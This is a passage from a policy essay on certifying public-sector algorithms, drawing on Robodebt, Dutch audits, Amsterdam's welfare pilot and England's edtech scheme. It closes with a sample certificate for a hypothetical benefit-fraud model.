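More data would not settle what counts as fair. Suppose 10% of claims from one group are false and 5% from another, and in both groups the model catches 43% of false claims and wrongly flags 3% of honest people. Honest people in both groups then face the same risk of being wrongly flagged. But 61% of flags in the first group are correct, compared with 43% in the second, so a flagged person from the second group is more likely to be honest. The office could equalise these shares by using a different threshold for each group, but honest people in the two groups would then face different risks.

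A laboratory can report both figures and check them against limits, which elected representatives should set after hearing from applicants. An equality body or a court can rule on whether the result amounts to discrimination. The laboratory should therefore certify a result such as "the rate of wrong flags was below 5% in every district" and avoid the word "fair".

Amsterdam's decision to stop is evidence that careful testing doesn't have to end in approval. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that the city also disclosed data on real applicants and several versions of the model in response to a public records request. Outsiders could then examine the failure. However, a council that advises the city on behalf of benefit recipients had opposed the project before the pilot, and a lower error rate would not necessarily have answered its objections.

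### Lawfulness and Australia's Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency ran a scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to look for people it had overpaid. The software used a simple calculation, with no machine learning. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it equally among the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits.

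Suppose a cleaner earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the second half. The cleaner truthfully reported no income in those 13 fortnights. Robodebt's calculation spread the wages over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so the cleaner seemed to have hidden A$13,000. Unless the cleaner could produce evidence such as old payslips, the agency demanded money back.

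Australian law based these benefits on people's actual income in each fortnight, so an average over the year could not prove that somebody owed a debt. In November 2019 the government accepted in the Federal Court that it had no legal basis for a debt it had raised against one claimant, Deanna Amato, by averaging her income. The court later put the total of unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people.

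A laboratory that tested the software against its specification would have found that it divided by 26 correctly every time. A better laboratory would have worked out from the law what 500 people had been entitled to, compared that with the debts the software produced, and quickly found the fault. Where the law gives one right answer for each case, testing can provide strong evidence that a system breaks the law.

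The legal questions about the benefit model are harder to test. The law may allow the office to investigate applicants but not to select them because they resemble people who committed fraud. The office also needs a lawful basis for using the data, and even a statute written for that purpose may not be enough. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to look for likely fraud, violated the right to private life.

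Only a court can settle whether a use is lawful. The office's lawyers can give an opinion and a regulator can investigate, but a certification body has no authority to settle the question. It can check that the office has published a signed legal opinion covering this version of the system and this use.

Publication matters because consulting lawyers is not enough of a safeguard. In 2014, before Robodebt began, Australian government lawyers advised that income averaging was inconsistent with the law. In 2023, a Royal Commission criticised the officials who went ahead. If the agency had needed to publish that advice to obtain a certificate, Robodebt would have been much harder to launch. Authorities will object that legal advice is confidential, but a certification scheme could let them instead publish a statement of the legal basis, signed by a named lawyer.

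### Governance and the Dutch public auditor

A management-system certificate under a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 can cover a public authority as well as a company, but the authority would normally choose and pay its own auditor. A public audit office doesn't get its business from the bodies it audits, and it reports to elected representatives.

The Netherlands Court of Audit (2021) developed a framework for auditing algorithms because it judged that they needed better scrutiny than ministers were giving them. Its *Understanding algorithms* describes a practical test on three algorithms and sets out five perspectives: governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls such as access rights, and ethics. An auditor applying them to the welfare office could check, for example, whether a named official answers for the model, whether anyone monitors it for bias, and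 whether former employees can still log in.

The following year the Court applied the framework to nine algorithms in use. *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022) reports that only three met all the requirements. The other six had problems ranging from poor control over the algorithm's performance and effects to bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. *An audit of 9 algorithms used by the Dutch government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022) gives an example of how government uses algorithms: processing rent allowance applications from thousands of people.

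Nine algorithms are too few to estimate how many government systems would fail, but they show that "basic requirements" can be demanding enough for real systems to fail them. Most of the AI pilots described earlier have not shown this. The Court published its results, including the failures, and the state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings and report to parliament.

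But a public auditor can seldom force an authority to stop. In 2021 Rotterdam's Court of Audit warned that the city's risk score for welfare fraud might draw on gender and residential area. The interior minister decided against a national investigation, according to the Dutch magazine Compact. Public auditors also can't examine everything. By 2024 Dutch government organisations were using at least 120 AI systems and had paid little or no attention to the risks of almost half of them (NL Times, *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems; risks often unclear*, 2024).

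A certification body could cover more systems by checking the same requirements under the public auditor's supervision. The auditor would repeat a random sample of the assessments, as in the Gujarat back-checks. The welfare office's certificate could then state that the office's governance met the public auditor's criteria in March, and give the date of the last repeat assessment.

### Reasons and appeals

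People can contest a decision only if they know about it, understand the reasons, and can reach someone who can change it. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a civil servant reviewed each person the tax authority's algorithm flagged, but received no information about why the score was high. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes this as part of a lack of accountability. If the reviewer doesn't know the reason for the score, the parent has little chance of rebutting it.

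An assessor can test most of this. For the benefit model, the assessor could show the office's letters to 60 people who have claimed benefits and ask them what the office suspects, what evidence would help and how to appeal. The assessor could also file trial appeals with known errors and measure how long a correction takes. A certificate could report the results as counts, such as "48 of 60 readers found the appeal deadline".

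The assessor needs to have someone independent review a random sample of refused claims, including those of people who never appealed. Counting appeals is less informative. Suppose a government office wrongly refuses 300 people's claims in a year, 30 of them appeal and 25 win. The appeals procedure seems to work well, but 275 people still don't have the money they are owed.

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, members of the administrative tribunal repeatedly ruled against income averaging in individual cases. The agency didn't challenge those rulings in a higher court and kept using the method against everyone else. An assessor should therefore also choose several successful appeals and find out whether the office looked for other people with the same problem.

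The right to appeal comes from law, and a tribunal or court decides whether a particular refusal was correct. The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in certain decisions that seriously affect them. A certifier can attest that the office's procedure worked in tests, but should not suggest that certification weakens an applicant's grounds for appeal.

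### England's plan to certify classroom technology

England may soon test how far a certificate can protect people who can't choose the products they use. On 10 November 2026, the Department for Education (DfE) opened a consultation on a safety certification scheme for education technology and AI. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the department would run the scheme itself, and that participation may become a legal requirement if too few suppliers volunteer.

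The proposals cover AI tutoring tools, platforms for pupils with special educational needs and disabilities, and management information systems, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026). Lucas adds filtering tools, which block harmful content. Suppliers would have to design their products to minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm.

Schools have asked for help choosing educational technology. *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'* (Kenney, 2026) cites a government-funded pilot that found a "persistent challenge" for schools in working out which products would meet their needs. *Edtech examined* (ICO, 2026) covers audits of 28 suppliers that the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, carried out during 2024 and 2025. Turner, on the news site Digit, reports that almost 70% had failed to recognise when they became legally responsible for deciding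 how to use children's information. These suppliers had agreed to be audited, so the rest of the market may be worse.

#### The product safety standards

The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, updated in January 2026, already sets standards for generative AI products. They cover filtering, monitoring, security, privacy, intellectual property, testing and governance. The update added cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation for commercial gain, according to the law firm Stone King's *The DfE updates its Gen AI product safety standards*. Management information systems and other products without generative AI would need further requirements.

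Many of the standards describe behaviour that an assessor could test directly. The tests and difficulties in this table are suggestions, not part of the department's guidance.

| What the standards expect | Possible test | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A tutor shows a full solution only after a genuine attempt by the learner | Invented pupils type nonsense, refuse to try or ask repeatedly | Testers must agree on what counts as a genuine attempt |
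| Filtering works throughout a conversation | Harmful requests arrive after an hour of ordinary homework questions | "Effectively and reliably" needs a number |
| The product alerts local supervisors when a pupil discloses a possible safeguarding issue | Testers send invented disclosures and time the alerts | A school may have entered the wrong contact details |
| The product avoids implying that it has emotions or personhood | Testers try to start a friendship with it | The standards allow some role play, for example in language lessons |
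| The developer publishes a plan for monitoring effects on child development | An assessor reads the plan and the results so far | Harm may take years to appear |

The standards also expect suppliers to test new versions for safety before release. The certification scheme will need a firm rule for this, because a supplier could change the language model behind a tutor partway through a school term.

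Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspects that many tools now in schools don't yet meet the updated standards, but suppliers can already announce that theirs do. Teachmate (2026), whose platform has more than 380,000 educator users, published a table of how it complies with each standard. Two of its executives had worked with the department to develop the standards. Teachmate considers the filtering standards inapplicable because its product is for teachers, and the department limits those standards to products for learners. A certifier would still want to check whether teachers let pupils use the product.

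#### The department as certifier

If the department is the only assessor, suppliers can't shop around for a lenient one, and the department doesn't depend on certification fees. But it sets education policy, wrote the standards, and would be judging products already used by the schools it oversees. If it refuses to certify a popular product, thousands of schools may have to replace the product, and ministers would have to explain why they hadn't acted sooner. Under the definitions in ISO/IEC 17000, the department's interest as a user might make it a second party, in which case its statements would not strictly be certification. An outside body could repeat some of the tests and publish any disagreement.

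Making the scheme compulsory would deal with the problem Edelman found in voluntary web seals, where bad sites were keener than good ones to take part. But it would cost small suppliers more, and a rushed legal requirement could produce paperwork that nobody has time to check. The department could start with the products that pose the greatest risks to children, such as AI tutors for young pupils.

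Even a strict safety certificate wouldn't show schools whether pupils learn anything from a product. In a poll cited in *Approaches to developing the education technology (EdTech) impact testbed*, 87% of teachers wanted clear proof that education technology is effective. Schools also want to be certain that the products they buy are safe, according to the education minister Paul Waugh in Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026). No certificate can offer that certainty. Powell explains in *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone* that an existing accreditation scheme for school filters is not a guarantee and doesn't cover monitoring, and that schools still need to test what they use.

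#### Documents and behaviour in ten platforms

Between September and December 2025, the EDDS Institute, which audits education technology, examined ten platforms widely used in Britain. Its auditors read the documents, inspected the technology, had suppliers walk them through the systems, and compared the suppliers' claims with what they observed. They covered eight areas, including data, security, safeguarding and AI governance. A strong result in one area could not make up for a failure in another.

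Suppliers generally offered policies and statements as evidence of compliance, and often couldn't show that their controls worked. Several that handled children's data could not produce a complete data protection impact assessment, evidence of security testing or clear safeguarding controls. Good documentation did not reliably indicate good practice, and some technically robust products came from suppliers with weak governance. The EDDS Institute told a parliamentary committee that existing certification schemes rely heavily on suppliers' own documents and can't reliably distinguish safe products from unsafe ones.

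The finding fits what Autischer and colleagues learned when they tested their emotion recogniser, but the published evidence has limits. The institute didn't name the suppliers or state how many of the ten passed. It treated restricted access as a governance risk and put absent and unverifiable controls in the same category, so part of the gap may reflect controls that suppliers had but wouldn't let auditors see. It also recommends a national system of independent audits and labels like its own, which would probably bring it work.

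Two sample labels in its evidence show how difficult grading is:

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Maths and spelling games for ages 5 to 14 | Records of young children's attendance, development and safeguarding, with AI summaries |
| Legal compliance | Strong | Strong |
| Cybersecurity | Strong | Strong |
| AI governance | Moderate | Moderate |
| Some of the listed problems | Incomplete data protection records, little documented penetration testing | Incomplete data protection impact assessment, login with a single factor |

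The list of problems is the most useful part of the label, because a school that read only the grades would conclude that both products were legally sound and secure. Yet the law requires a data protection impact assessment for high-risk processing, and Vendor B holds sensitive records about young children. The department's cybersecurity standards also call for multi-factor authentication on accounts with access to sensitive data. The institute may have had good reasons for its grades, but a buyer can't see them.

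### Government rules that don't rely on certificates

Certification is one way to control public-sector AI systems. Several governments instead require public authorities to assess their own use of AI and to give people certain protections.

| Rule | What the authority has to do | Who checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU fundamental rights impact assessment | Describe how it will use the system, who could be harmed, how staff will oversee it and how people can complain | The authority itself, which notifies the market surveillance authority | Nobody has to approve the assessment before use |
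| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Complete and publish the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, test for bias, explain decisions and offer recourse | Outside or internal experts review systems above the lowest impact level | The impact level depends on the department's own answers |
| Australia's pilot AI assurance framework, 2024 | Rate the risks of a planned use, and complete a full assessment unless all of them are low | Mainly the agency's own officials | Officials who underrate the risks can skip most of the work |
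| US federal rules for high-impact AI, April 2025 | Test before use, assess the impact, monitor, train staff, and provide human oversight and appeals | A reviewer in the agency who did not help to develop the system | The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement |

A fundamental rights impact assessment under the AI Act covers the deployment, which the software company's internal control doesn't. The welfare office would have to specify the groups of people its use might affect and what it will do if harm occurs. It can reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case, but has to update it if the facts change. A thoughtful assessment could expose the danger of stopping payments as soon as a flag appears, but a careless office could write only two paragraphs about its commitment to equality.

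Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which the Canadian certification pilot borrowed as a measuring tool, sorts systems into four levels, with safeguards that depend on the stakes. At the top two levels, a person has to make the final decision, and at the highest, the department also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Departments also have to consult their lawyers from the concept stage. That requirement is sensible, but legal advice is not enough on its own, since Australia's welfare agency had it too.

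The American rules come from a memorandum by the White House's budget office. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies have to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet the minimum practices, unless they have a waiver. This gives the rules more force than a requirement only to complete an assessment. But they bind only federal agencies, and state governments run many American benefit programmes.

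These rules can cover questions that a product certificate leaves open, such as whether the office has a good reason to use the model and enough staff to review its flags. But the authorities mostly answer those questions about themselves, and an independent laboratory's test results would make it harder for them to answer optimistically. The welfare office could require a product certificate first and then use the measured error rates in its rights assessment. Officials would find it difficult to describe the effect on honest applicants as minimal if the assessment showed 5,700 wrong flags a year.

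### Help for small buyers, or cover for bad decisions

Small authorities have the most to gain from certificates. Most Dutch government organisations that use AI have no more than three systems, according to NL Times, and few could justify hiring a specialist to test them. Hundreds of schools may also use the same product, and it makes little sense for each to investigate its security separately. Digital Promise argues that its badge lets American school districts buy without relying on marketing promises. Jen Persson, who campaigns for children's privacy in schools, told Schools Week that many schools lack the capacity to find what the ICO's audits found (*Ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools*). The ICO named no products, so schools still couldn't tell which ones to avoid. A public certificate that listed a product's problems would help them.

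Certificates can also give officials somebody else to blame. After a wrongful refusal, the office can blame the laboratory, the laboratory can cite the limits of its test, and the company can blame the office's settings. The applicant has no contract with the laboratory and may struggle to sue it, as PIP's patients did. A sensible rule would keep the authority responsible for every decision it makes with a certified product and require one named official to sign for the product's use.

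A deeper objection is that a certificate makes a questionable use of AI look settled. Once a laboratory has measured the rate of wrong flags to a tenth of a percentage point, a council may spend its meeting on whether 2.9% is low enough and never discuss whether to score poor people for suspicion of fraud. That would suit the company selling the model. Officials may also treat the objections of people who reject such scoring altogether as technical misunderstandings.

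Amsterdam's experience counts partly against this objection, because the city tested its model thoroughly and then dropped it. But Amsterdam ran the project itself and could stop without breaking a contract or contradicting a certifier. An office that has just paid for a certified product will be more reluctant to stop. The elected council should therefore vote on whether to use the system before certification starts, with a real option to refuse, and vote again when the results are in.

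### A certificate for the benefit model

Suppose version 3.0 of the benefit product has passed its tests with the new language model. The scheme owner could issue this certificate:

> This certificate covers version 3.0 of the benefit product at this welfare office, with a threshold of 0.8 and the language model that the supplier introduced in September 2029. An accredited laboratory, chosen by the scheme owner, tested the product on 5,000 of the office's past applications. The product wrongly flagged 109 of 4,750 honest applicants, or 2.3%. The laboratory is 95% confident that the long-run rate for similar applicants is below 2.7%. In the worst district, the product wrongly flagged 18 of 475 honest applicants, or 3.8%. The limit there is 5%, but the sample is too small to rule out a rate slightly above it. The product flagged 224 files in total, including 115 of the 250 false claims. Choosing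 224 files at random would have found about 11 false claims. In a separate test, 48 of 60 people who read the office's letter could find the appeal deadline. This certificate applies only while an investigator reads each flagged file before any payment stops. It expires on 14 October 2031, or earlier if the public register shows a suspension or withdrawal.

The same page would list what the laboratory did not assess:

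| Not assessed | What the office has published | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the law allows the office to select people this way | A lawyer's signed statement of the legal basis | A court |
| Whether honest people of some ethnic origins, or with disabilities, receive more wrong flags | Nothing yet; the office plans a test in 2030 | An equality body or a court |
| Whether the office governs all its AI systems well | Its own internal review | The public auditor |
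| Whether appeals reach the right result | The number of appeals and their outcomes | A tribunal |
| Whether the office should score applicants for suspicion at all | The minutes of a council vote in June 2029 | Elected representatives |

The company would prefer to advertise the test results without the second table, so the scheme's rules should forbid anyone from showing either without the other. The office should also have to fill in every cell of the middle column, even if the entry is "nothing". A councillor or an applicant's lawyer can then ask why the office started using the model before testing it for ethnic bias.
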